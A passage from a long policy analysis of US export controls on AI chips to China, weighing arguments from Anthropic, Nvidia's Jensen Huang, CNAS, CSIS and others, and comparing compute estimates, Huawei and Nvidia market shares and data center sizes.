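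Chhabra considers chipmaking equipment the most durable form of leverage. A buyer can stockpile or smuggle finished chips, but a factory needs a full set of machines, parts and servicing that are exceptionally hard to replace with Chinese versions. McGuire expects Huawei to produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, even on generous assumptions about its output. Anthropic argues that the controls did not create China's drive to make its own chips, since Beijing's largest semiconductor programs began years earlier.

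Blablová and Rahman's Epoch AI article *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (2025) supports part of this case. They looked at 130 language models that Chinese developers trained from 2017 to 2024 and found that over 90% used Western hardware. They expected China to stay at least one chip generation behind for the next few years, but wrote that training a frontier model on inferior hardware is still possible, though more expensive.

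### Three million H200s

In December 2025, after Trump had announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, McGuire estimated that exporting three million of the chips in 2026 would give China more computing power that year than it could otherwise make in a year until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Amodei said the next month that such sales were "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" (Bloomberg, *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is 'Crazy'*, 2026).

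The estimate rests on these assumptions:

- Nvidia ships three million H200s to China in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027.
- Huawei makes two million accelerators in 2026, half of them Ascend 910Cs and half Ascend 950s, and four million Ascend 950s in 2027. This is McGuire's high case, double the median one.
- Huawei's output stands for all Chinese production.
- Every chip counts at its advertised total processing performance (TPP).

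Manufacturers' published speeds allow a rough check. Blablová and Rahman list the 910C at 752 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of 752 × 16 = 12,032. Huawei's roadmap gives the 950 a lower TPP than the 910C, so neither chip exceeds 12,032.

| | Chips | TPP per chip | Total TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 exports, 2026 | 3 million | 15,832 | 47.5 billion |
| Huawei, 2026, high case | 2 million | at most 12,032 | at most 24.1 billion |
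| Huawei, 2027, high case | 4 million | below 12,032 | below 48.1 billion |

The H200s alone would provide about twice Huawei's maximum for 2026 and roughly its maximum for 2027. China would also have its own 2026 chips, so even four million Ascends in 2027 would fall short of the combined total. That moves the date to 2028 at the earliest. Whether it is 2028 or 2029 depends on how fast production grows after 2027, the last year for which McGuire gives production figures. It also depends on the Ascend 960, which Huawei plans for the end of 2027 and which would be its first chip to outperform the H200.

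McGuire's calculation uses advertised speeds, which overstates Huawei's performance relative to Nvidia's because Huawei's chips fall further below their specifications in practice. It also leaves out other Chinese designers, which understates China's output, but by a smaller amount. McGuire estimates that 300,000 chips from Cambricon, one of Huawei's Chinese competitors, would equal about 12% of Huawei's high-case output for 2025. The calculation covers only chips that China makes or legally imports, so it excludes those that Chinese companies can smuggle or rent.

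The least certain figure is the three million exports, which McGuire chose before the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its volume limit and before Beijing restricted imports. If the 879,000 chips that BIS approved through May 2026 had all been H200s and had arrived, they would have added about 14 billion TPP. That is more than the 12 billion or less that Huawei would make in 2026 in McGuire's median case, so exports could matter a great deal even if they were far lower than McGuire assumed.

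For Nvidia, by contrast, three million H200s would be about 9% of the computing power it produced in 2026. If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance split the 2026 shipments equally, McGuire writes, each could put 750,000 chips in one place. The largest data center operating when he wrote, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, had the equivalent of about 275,000.

### Scarcity

CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026) argues that selling chips to China now leaves fewer for American customers, because manufacturing has replaced electricity as the tightest limit on new data centers. Before 2026, a supporter of sales could argue that Nvidia would make more chips to meet Chinese demand. TSMC's 3-nanometer factories ran at about 70% of capacity in early 2025, but they have run near or above 100% since late that year, and new factories take two to four years to build. Memory is also scarce,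 partly because a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory uses three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. H100s, which normally lose value as they age, cost more to rent in spring 2026 than several years earlier.

CNAS concludes that the allocation of chips is "zero-sum". Even an older chip such as the H200 uses wafers, memory and packaging that could go into a newer one. The best evidence is that in March 2026, when regulatory uncertainty held up H200 sales to China, Nvidia moved TSMC capacity to its next-generation Vera Rubin chips, which OpenAI, Google and other American companies had ordered. CNAS therefore doubts that any exporter could credibly certify, as the January rule requires, that its sales to China divert no capacity from American customers.

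The exchange isn't exactly one for one, because TSMC makes the H200's logic die on an older process than Vera Rubin's. The two therefore compete less directly for wafers than the H200 and Blackwell do. The shortage will also end eventually. TSMC's chief executive said in April 2026 that supply would not meet demand until 2027, while the head of the memory maker SK Hynix thought the memory shortage could last until 2030. Once supply catches up, sales to China will take less away from American buyers, but the chips will add just as much to China's computing power, so supporters of the controls would still object to the sales.

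### What the lead is for

Amodei argued in January 2025 that AI able to outperform almost everyone at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his view, whether China had such systems would depend on how many chips it could get. If it got enough, both countries would have them, and China might pull ahead militarily by directing more talent and money to defense and drawing on its larger industrial base. If it did not, only the United States and its allies would have such systems, at least for a time, and they might use them to build better AI and make their lead last.

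Anthropic argues that even short leads matter militarily, because a government can deploy a new AI capability within weeks. It says the Chinese military already buys commercial models, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of uncrewed vehicles.

A country that leads in AI can fix its software before others can attack it with equally good models. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that finds software vulnerabilities and combines them into attacks. Firefox's developers used it to fix more security bugs in one month than they had fixed in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

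Chhabra's example is a hacking campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Anthropic's Claude Code to target about 30 organizations, and the AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. Because the model was American, the case supports controlling access to models more than it supports controlling chips.

The last reason is that a longer lead leaves more time for safety work. Anthropic argues that when competitors are close behind, companies feel pressure to release models before testing them properly, and governments hesitate to regulate. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed that developers slow down. Spending an extra year or two on alignment (making models reliably do what people intend) before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure. A country could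 use part of a two-year lead this way, but with only a two-month lead it would soon fall behind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) also wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". The Chinese reaction suggests that doing both may be difficult. China's commerce ministry called the September essay evidence that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony", according to *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). A Chinese technology commentator objected that Amodei accepted the need for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Anthropic, by contrast, expects talks to go best when the American lead is large.

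A Tsinghua University researcher whom Stan cites pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models. Anthropic also needs the chips that Chinese companies would buy, so it stands to gain commercially from the policy it recommends. McGuire and CNAS, who are outside the industry, reach much the same conclusions as Anthropic.

### Why the effect might take years

In January 2025, more than two years after the first controls, DeepSeek released R1, a model that matched OpenAI's o1 in many respects. Amodei argued that this did not mean the controls had failed. DeepSeek reportedly had 50,000 Hopper chips, perhaps a third to a half as many as a major American developer. They included H800s, which Nvidia had probably shipped before the October 2023 rule, and H20s, which it could still sell. Amodei thought this mix showed that the controls were working, because without them DeepSeek would probably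 have had only H100s. However, a rule against new purchases did not stop DeepSeek from using the chips it already had.

Older stockpiled chips quickly become less useful if leading training runs keep growing. At McGuire's growth rate of 4.2 times a year, a cluster just large enough for a leading run provides less than a quarter of the compute needed one year later and about 6% after two years. Amodei expected the controls to widen the gap greatly with the next generation of clusters. He thought smuggling would not close it, because a country can hide $1 billion of chip purchases but would struggle to hide $10 billion or $100 billion.

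Chhabra blames part of the delay on the Biden administration, which he thinks acted too slowly to prevent stockpiling. He also argues that China's position should be compared with where it would be if there had been no controls. That comparison is fair in principle, but nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

Anthropic changed its explanation for why Chinese models remained close. In January 2025 Amodei pointed to chips bought before the bans. He set aside distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, and treated smuggling as too small to matter much. By May 2026 Anthropic credited the talent of Chinese researchers but mainly emphasized smuggled chips, data centers abroad and distillation.

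The argument that export controls protect the US lead depends most on the claim that an advantage in compute produces an advantage in capability. Even if the United States controlled every scarce input and China failed to replace them, Chinese models might stay close if distillation and efficient training made up for the missing chips. Anthropic estimated in May 2026 that American models were at least several months ahead. It thinks the lead could reach 12 to 24 months by 2028 if the government stops both distillation and evasion of chip controls. If the lead does not grow as chip restrictions tighten, that will count against the argument, though supporters could still blame distillation.

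## The case that export controls fail or backfire

Critics of the controls make two separate arguments. The commercial argument is that the controls send Chinese customers, along with their money and their programmers, to Huawei, which then becomes a stronger competitor everywhere. The technical argument is that Chinese developers who could not get enough chips found methods that need fewer, so having less compute no longer makes their models much weaker. Either argument could be right without the other, and they conflict slightly, because the fewer chips a developer needs, the less its business is worth to Nvidia or Huawei.

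### Customers and their software

Jensen Huang of Nvidia is the best-known advocate of the commercial argument. In an interview that ABC News quoted in June 2026, he said Nvidia had "about 95% market share" in China before the controls. In May 2025 he called the controls "a failure" and put the share at 50%, according to the German broadcaster DW. By 2026 he put it at zero, counting only direct sales, and said the policy had "largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). These are Huang's own figures, and the research firm Bernstein estimated Nvidia's share at 66% for 2024.

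Besides lost sales, critics complain that the controls push Chinese companies to use Huawei's chips, which helps Huawei's software improve. AI programs rely on routines tuned to a particular chip, for tasks such as multiplying matrices or passing data between processors. Nvidia has been building its collection of routines and tools, CUDA, since the mid-2000s. A company that moves to Huawei's chips finds that some routines are slow, broken or missing. Its engineers report the faults, write the missing routines and often publish their work, so the next customer starts with better software. Better software alone can raise a chip's output severalfold, as in Epoch AI's example.

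Huang described the same loop from Nvidia's side in Stratechery's *An Interview with Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang About Chip Controls* (2025). The more chips a company has in use, the more developers write software for them. Their work improves applications, which sells more chips.

Huang expects the effect to spread beyond China through open-weight models. He fears that Chinese open-weight models will come to run best on Huawei's chips, which would give a buyer in Africa or Southeast Asia who wanted a free Chinese model a reason to buy Chinese hardware too. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel that it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. He doesn't object to the models themselves, and said in July 2026 that American companies should "absolutely" be free to use them, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang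 defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026).

Huang often says that half the world's AI developers are in China. At other times he says that half the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that many of them work at American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. The researchers at American companies will keep writing software for American chips whatever the export rules are, so the controls can push only the rest toward Huawei.

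Huang does not ask for unrestricted sales. In *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he told the Senate Banking Committee that the world's AI infrastructure should run on American technology, and that the United States should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. The practical disagreement is over how good a chip China may buy. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that moving from H20s to H200s shrinks the performance gap between Nvidia's best chip and the best it can sell to China from 23.6 times to 3.54 times. These ratios appear to be in TPP, which counts the newest chips' 4-bit speed. Chips good enough to keep Chinese developers on CUDA would also let them train much better models.

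### Would selling chips keep China on Nvidia?

One of Patel's objections to Huang was that developers can switch chips, since Anthropic runs its models on Nvidia, Google and Amazon hardware. Huang replied that this takes a lot of work and that the models don't run better elsewhere. Both points are plausible, because a leading developer can pay engineers to adapt its software to several chips, but a small company that downloads a model probably can't. Lock-in is therefore likely to be weakest at the Chinese companies that train the best models, and stronger among the foreign buyers that Huang worries about.

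Patel also pointed out that Tesla and Apple sold excellent products in China without preventing the rise of Chinese rivals. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, gives a reason in *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*: most of Tesla's early Chinese employees reportedly now work for its Chinese competitors. But CSIS warns against drawing firm conclusions from such anecdotes. Huang replied to Patel that people can change car brands from one day to the next, whereas software ties them to a computing platform.

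Huang argues that Nvidia would beat Huawei in China because its chips are better, but also that China has all the compute it needs without them. When Patel asked how both could be true, Huang said that customers who can't get the best product buy the second best, and that Nvidia's chips are better mainly because they are easier to program. That explains why Huawei gains customers, but selling Nvidia's chips to China would still help Chinese researchers do more, because the chips are easier to program. Huang conceded that sales would give China more compute but said the benefits to American industry outweighed this.

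Chinese demand for Nvidia chips has persisted despite the controls. Huang said at the Senate hearing in December 2026 that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, Mollman reports. Smuggling undercuts the claim that the controls deny China compute, but it also suggests that Huawei has not yet satisfied its customers, and developers who use the smuggled chips are still writing for CUDA.

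Some critics would control different goods. Ben Thompson, who interviewed Huang for Stratechery, thinks the United States has its policy backward because it restricts chips but lets China buy chipmaking equipment, which is much easier to track. His view on equipment is close to that of supporters of the controls, such as Chhabra.

### Revenue and research at American chipmakers

Huang told Stratechery that the Chinese market was worth about $50 billion a year, and that the H20 ban had cost Nvidia $15 billion in sales and the US government perhaps $3 billion in tax. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) extends the argument to the whole industry. In its economic model, lost Chinese sales reduce revenue, which in turn reduces spending on research for the next generation of chips. The model assumes a decoupling scenario, so its results are projections.

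CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found no evidence that they did. The study used investor statements from the 30 companies in a leading semiconductor stock index to identify which ones the controls had affected. It then compared research spending in the two years before and after each set of restrictions.

| | Affected companies | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Research spending after the 2019 restrictions on Huawei | about +30% | about +30% |
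| Patent filings after the 2019 restrictions | +21% | +12% |
| Research spending after the October 2022 controls | +68% | +27% |

Patent figures for the later period were not yet available, because patent offices publish applications with an 18-month delay.

The result rules out a collapse in research but can't show whether the controls slowed it. The October 2022 rule applied to companies that supplied AI data centers, and that market boomed just afterward. CSIS names the boom and government subsidies as likely explanations. Research at these companies might have grown even faster with full access to China. The study period also ended in 2024, when Nvidia could still sell H20s in China, so the result doesn't cover the effect of losing nearly the whole Chinese market.

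Nvidia's later results are better evidence on that point. Xinhua reported in November 2026 that Nvidia's quarterly revenue had doubled in a year to $115.8 billion. At that rate Nvidia takes in about $463 billion a year, so winning the entire $50 billion Chinese market that Huang described in 2025 would raise its revenue by only about 11%. That market has probably grown since, but while accelerators are as scarce as CNAS describes, Nvidia can sell most of its chips to other buyers. Lost Chinese sales are more likely to reduce its research budget once supply catches up with demand.

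Companies without other buyers waiting have suffered more. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York found that US firms affected by export controls lost revenue, profit and jobs. They ended relationships with Chinese customers and did not form new ones, according to CSIS's *Collateral Damage*. The New York Fed estimated that these firms lost $130 billion in stock market value, according to the think tank CEPA. The New York Fed study covered many industries, which may be why its findings differ so much from those for 30 large chip companies.

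### China's drive for its own chips

The record supports Anthropic's reply that Beijing's drive for its own chips predates the controls. China's 13th Five-Year Plan, which began in 2016, already made technological self-reliance a national priority. According to a CSIS report summarized in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher Export Controls Should Make China Tech Goals as Expensive and Complicated* (2024), critics wrongly assume that Chinese strategy depends mainly on what the United States does. The report argues that if American companies sold China nuclear submarines, they would earn large profits for a while, and China would copy the submarines as fast as it could.

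But if Huang's 95% figure is roughly right, years of government plans and encouragement had barely moved Chinese buyers away from Nvidia. The controls gave them a reason to switch, because they could no longer count on getting the better chip. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* concludes that the controls limit China's access in the short term while "inadvertently catalyzing" its push for independence.

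The best causal evidence that export controls spur Chinese innovation comes from an earlier American rule. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of civilian goods with military uses. Officials had proposed restricting 77 product categories but dropped 18 of them. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares Chinese companies that had imported the restricted goods with companies that had imported only the dropped ones. The companies that had imported restricted goods raised research spending by 49% and patent applications by 41% relative to the others. Among Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods, patent applications for related technology more than quadrupled.

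Patents measure a company's effort to innovate, so the study does not show that the affected companies caught up. Their imports of the controlled goods from all countries fell by 55%, so they had less of those goods for years. An advanced accelerator is probably harder to replace than most goods on the 2007 list because it depends on lithography machines, memory and packaging. Still, the result makes it hard to argue that controls have no effect on Chinese innovation just because Beijing wanted independence anyway.

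Both sides can therefore be right, if the controls slow China now but strengthen its chip industry later. The Cipher Brief reports that the controls have "supercharged" a decades-old effort, but also quotes an analyst who says they still greatly hinder Chinese AI development. Someone who expects the next few years of AI to be decisive, as Amodei does, would accept a stronger Huawei later in exchange for a delay now. Huang rejects that trade. He told Patel that if these years are critical, the world's models should be built on American technology during them.

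### Scarcity and efficient methods

The technical argument became popular in January 2025, when DeepSeek's models appeared to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) summed it up as "Scarcity fosters innovation". It argued that companies with almost unlimited compute have little reason to use it efficiently, while Chinese engineers had to find efficient methods, which China will still have when it eventually makes leading chips of its own. The article appeared within days of the market panic over DeepSeek, and it made its conclusion conditional on the company's cost claims.

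Huang made a similar argument to Patel, saying that most advances in AI have come from better algorithms and that China can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them, since it has abundant electricity. Huawei's chip chief, He Tingbo, was more guarded when asked how the company's technology compared with its rivals'. "We have found pretty good solutions," she said, according to ABC News, but she did not know who would advance faster.

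In *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026) make the broadest attempt to measure China's response. They argue that the controls made open-weight models more attractive in China because anyone can run and modify them without depending on a foreign supplier. Openness can also stretch scarce compute, because outside developers improve a published model on their own hardware. In a sample of almost 2,000 American and Chinese models, the best modified versions repeatedly matched or beat the originals, with the largest gain for small models.

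Jin and colleagues looked for a reaction to American policy by counting forks on the code-sharing site GitHub, which are copies of a project that developers make to work on it. Forks of language model projects rose around the time of four American policy announcements from 2022 to 2024, by 0.143 per project per week in the Chinese series and 0.012 in the American one. The Chinese increase is about twelve times as large, but it amounts to one extra fork per project every seven weeks.

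The study lacked locations for most developers, so it used the time of day, counting activity up to hour 17 as Chinese and later activity as American. If those hours are in Universal Time, as GitHub's records normally are, the "Chinese" series also includes Europe's working day and the American morning. DeepSeek also released its V3 model less than four weeks after the December 2024 rule, so developers may have been responding to the model rather than to the rule.

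Jin and colleagues also found that China published more papers on efficient AI, relative to the United States, after October 2022. They compared numbers of contributions rather than shares, and Chinese AI research was growing quickly overall, so some of the increase would have happened without any change of emphasis. They describe their findings as associations. Chinese support for open source also predates the controls. China called for open innovation in a 2015 strategy and promoted open-source communities in the Five-Year Plan that began in 2021. Xi Jinping repeated the call at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in 2026.

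RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) answers the technical argument the same way Amodei does, by saying that efficient methods also help whoever has more chips. It adds that if scarcity were good for research, startups with few chips would lead the field. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has called the embargo on advanced chips the company's main constraint. RAND also estimates that the compute needed for a given result halved about every eight months for 12 years, which compounds to a roughly 262,000-fold reduction. Most of that period came before the controls began in October 2022.

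These rates also show why a large shortage of compute might produce only a short delay. Halving every eight months makes a given amount of compute about 2.8 times as productive each year. Multiplying that by McGuire's 4.2-fold annual growth in leading training runs gives:

2.8 × 4.2 ≈ 12

On these figures, a developer with one-tenth of the leader's compute would reach the leader's present level in about 11 months if it used the same methods and its compute grew at the same rate. Chinese models could therefore stay within a year of American ones even if compute mattered as much as ever. To show that compute matters less, critics need evidence that Chinese developers are closer to American ones than their compute would predict, and that they did not get there by distilling American models or using chips missing from the estimates.

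### The Cold War embargo

Supporters and critics of export controls both cite CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* concludes that it worked. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a review that found no substantial evidence of a large effect on Soviet technology.

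*Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) concludes that the Cold War embargo probably delayed Soviet technological progress. A Pentagon official estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But allies resented the growing list of banned goods, and companies evaded the controls. In the best-known case, a Japanese and a Norwegian firm sold the Soviets machinery for making quieter submarine propellers. The article attributes the Soviet lag mainly to an economy that could not put new technology to wide use. Because China's economy can do so, the Soviet precedent offers less support for controls on China.

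### The questions in dispute

Much of the disagreement comes down to matters of fact:

- How much compute does each country have? Huang told Patel that the United States has a hundred times as much as anywhere else, and also that China has plenty. Patel cited estimates that China has a tenth as much as the United States.
- How many good accelerators can China make? Huang says Huawei ships millions and has enough logic dies and memory. McGuire expects its output to be tiny beside Nvidia's.
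- How much restricted compute do Chinese companies get through smuggling and rental? The more they get, the less their success shows that they can manage without it.
- How far behind are Chinese models, and has the distance changed as the rules tightened?
- Have the controls made Chinese developers train smaller models, or train them later, than they otherwise would have?
- Would Chinese companies have stayed with Nvidia if the United States had kept selling to them? This is the hardest to test. The 2026 H200 approvals might have helped, but by then Beijing was restricting imports, and nobody knows whether it would have done so without the earlier controls.

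## Who sells AI accelerators and who holds the computing power

Available estimates put American compute at five to 14 times China's, much closer to the tenfold figure Patel cited than to Huang's hundredfold figure. The result depends on whether the analyst counts chips by location, owner or known site. Most of the estimates come from Epoch AI, which estimates how many chips each designer has sold and then works out where they went.

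### The world market

Epoch AI estimates that the AI accelerators sold worldwide by the end of 2025 totaled 17.1 million H100e, and that Nvidia supplied over 60% of this. Google came second and owned almost 4 million H100e of TPUs, with a confidence interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). That is between a fifth and a quarter of the world total, and leaves roughly 15% for Amazon, AMD and Huawei together.

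Shipments of Google's TPUs are also growing quickly. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which has the TPUs made, shipped about 800,000 in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the second. Their combined compute grew more, doubling to 2 million H100e, because the newer TPUs are faster. That is half as much TPU compute as Google had accumulated by the end of 2025. Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs directly to outside customers such as Anthropic, which would put the TPUs in more direct competition with Nvidia's chips.

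Amazon's growth is harder to measure. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* describes its figures for the company's Trainium chip as the least certain of all. Large data centers known to use Trainium set a minimum, but estimates above it rely on indirect evidence and a few analysts.

Huawei is much smaller than its prominence in the policy debate might suggest. The market research firm IDC found that it shipped 572,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). If all had been Ascend 910Cs, which have 76% of the H100's 16-bit speed, they would have amounted to about 435,000 H100e. Broadcom shipped more than twice that in the second quarter alone. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, so Huawei's share of the world's new compute is probably under 3%. Nvidia's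 largest challenger is therefore Google, and export controls have little to do with that competition.

Nvidia's lead is probably larger by revenue than by compute. Google and Amazon keep most of their own chips and report no sales of them, so Epoch AI values a TPU at what Google pays Broadcom for it. Nvidia's prices include a gross margin of around 75%. Epoch AI records that Nvidia's revenue from AI processors and the servers around them rose from $11.3 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2023 to $102.3 billion two years later.

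Revenue is also a poor guide to growth in compute, because newer chips cost less for the same speed. Epoch AI estimates that a GB300 costs $38,000 to $49,000. That is less than twice the typical price of a Hopper chip in 2025, for 2.5 times the 8-bit speed.

All these totals are approximate. Epoch AI describes Google's 5 million or so H100e, including Nvidia chips, as roughly a quarter of the world's compute, which implies a total of about 20 million rather than 17.1 million. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a total of just over 15 million. Most of Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals for chip sales span about a factor of two. Nvidia, Google and Huawei differ by more than that, so this uncertainty does not affect their order.

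### Where the compute is and who owns it

Epoch AI has published three sets of national or corporate shares. The newest, in its *Geopolitics of AI*, is based on customs records and domestic production.

| What Epoch AI counted | Date | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute that has ended up in each country since 2022 | October 2026 | 72% | about 10% |
| Compute by owner | End of 2025 | 71% (five companies) | just over 5% |
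| Performance of known GPU clusters | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |

The five companies are Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle. Epoch AI calculates that their share rose from 63% at the start of 2024. Google owned about five times as much compute as all Chinese companies combined.

The 72% figure is the share of compute located in the United States, while the 71% figure is the share held by five American companies. A chip that Microsoft runs in Ireland counts only toward the 71%, and one that the cloud company CoreWeave runs in Texas counts only toward the 72%. American companies as a group must own more than 71%, since CoreWeave, xAI and many smaller firms are outside the five.

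Differences in method help explain why China's share is 10% in one estimate and 5% in another. The ownership data covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon and Huawei. It leaves out other Chinese designers, three of which shipped almost 500,000 accelerators in 2025, by IDC's count. The customs-based estimate includes chips that China makes itself.

Smuggled chips could account for more of the gap. The ownership estimate is based on sales that companies disclose or analysts report, so a chip that a Malaysian firm buys and illegally sends on to China counts as a sale to someone outside China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100e had reached China this way by the end of 2025. Counting them as Chinese-owned would raise China's share of the world total of 17.1 million H100e from just over 5% to about 9%. Customs records may include some of these chips, because an importer can declare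 a server on arrival in China even if the exporter disguised its destination.

The dates matter too. Epoch AI finds that the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, the most recent year's sales make up about 60% of everything sold so far:

1 ÷ (1 + 1/2.5 + 1/2.5² + …) = 0.6

The location and ownership estimates both count all chips sold to date, without subtracting those that have failed or gone out of use. Subtracting them would change little because most of the chips are so new. But a country's share of the total can change quickly if its purchases stop for a year, as China's purchases of the H20 largely did in 2025. Epoch AI found that the Chinese companies' share had fallen over time.

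That decline may help explain why China's share is higher in the cluster data, the oldest of the three estimates. The world's stock of compute has probably grown about fourfold since May 2025. Epoch AI compiled the cluster list from public reports about individual sites, often estimating a site's speed from its electricity supply. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound because they cover only verified systems and China discloses little about its computing infrastructure. China's actual share could still be below 15%, because the list also misses American chips, especially those in smaller installations, and may miss proportionally more of them.

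None of the three shows who uses the compute. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company that owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore own almost no chips in these figures, although they are among the largest users, and Google's total includes chips that it rents to Anthropic or uses to choose advertisements. For the same reason, China's total leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centers. If ByteDance rents chips in Malaysia, a count by location assigns them to Malaysia, and a count by ownership assigns them to the cloud company.

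The figures on where computing power is located and who owns it are the most useful for the argument about export controls. They suggest that China has between a fourteenth and a seventh as much computing power as the United States, not counting what it rents abroad. The upper estimate includes Chinese-made chips and may include some smuggled ones.

### Horinger and Colossus 2

National totals don't show how much linked compute a developer can use for one training run. The size of a single data center gives some idea of that amount. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, has Ascend 910B and 910C chips equivalent to 81,000 H100s, that its computing equipment draws 170 megawatts, and that it cost $6.4 billion.

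Huawei doesn't publish these numbers, so Epoch AI's analysts inferred them from satellite images, company disclosures and what they knew about chip supply. They judged that a building was running when the images showed its cooling fans moving, and they estimated its power from the size of the cooling equipment. In March 2026, for example, they saw water vapor above the first building's cooling towers but none above the fourth, which still had a crane over it.

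Builders began clearing land at Horinger in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025 with 19,000 H100e. The site reached 41,000 in May 2026 and 81,000 in August. Epoch AI expects it to reach 104,000 by the end of 2026 and 141,000 in early 2028.

The largest AI data center in the world is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceX, the owner of xAI. Epoch AI calculates that Horinger has just 7% of its capacity. That implies a size for Colossus 2 of

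81,000 ÷ 0.07 ≈ 1.2 million H100e

This is plausible, since the 2025 cluster list recorded a plan for 550,000 Blackwell chips there, equivalent to 1.4 million H100s. Even at its projected 2028 size, Horinger would have about an eighth of the compute that Colossus 2 has now.

China had between 1.5 and 2 million H100e of compute at the end of 2025, counting both Epoch AI's estimate of what Chinese companies bought legally and its median estimate of smuggled chips. Horinger has at most about 5% of that total, so most of China's compute is at other sites, about which less is known. Some of them may be larger than Horinger, but one site would need more than half of the 2025 total to match what Colossus 2, in the United States, has now.

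### China's market by number of chips

IDC's figures for the Chinese market count chips, so they give a very different impression from the figures for compute. The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market* relays an IDC report seen by Reuters that covers all of 2025, and TechNode relays another, also seen by Reuters, that covers January to June 2026. AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives the total for those six months.

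| | 2025 units | 2025 share | First half of 2026 units | First half of 2026 share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2.2 million | 55% | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 812,000 | 20% | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | 265,000 | 7% | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | 116,000 | 3% | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | 116,000 | 3% | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Whole market | about 4 million | | 2.008 million | |

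Nvidia's shipments fell 44% from the first half of 2025, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than they had a year earlier.

Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that in the first half of 2026, non-GPU accelerators, which include Huawei's Ascend chips, outsold GPUs in China for the first time, by 1.016 million to 991,000. Non-GPU shipments had grown by almost 80% in a year, while GPU shipments had fallen by 26%. IDC expects the whole market to grow by 19% in 2026 and GPU shipments to fall by 9%. GPU shipments would have to grow in the second half to meet that forecast.

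By IDC's count, Nvidia still shipped more accelerators to China than any other company. Huang's complaint that Nvidia has lost China was based on direct sales, while IDC appears to count something broader.

### Which Nvidia chips did IDC count?

IDC's report did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34% market share or whether they included the B200 and B300, Blackwell chips that Nvidia is not allowed to sell in China, according to *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix). Nvidia did not comment. AdValorem states that those two chips are absent from the data, but nothing in the Reuters account supports this.

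Neither of the obvious candidates, the H200 and the H20, fits well. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), Nvidia was still having little success selling its advanced chips in China in June, and H20 sales had almost stopped the year before. At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, 678,000 H200s would have cost $15 billion to $20 billion, and the same number of H20s $7 billion to $9 billion. Sales on either scale would contradict Huang's claim of zero direct share.

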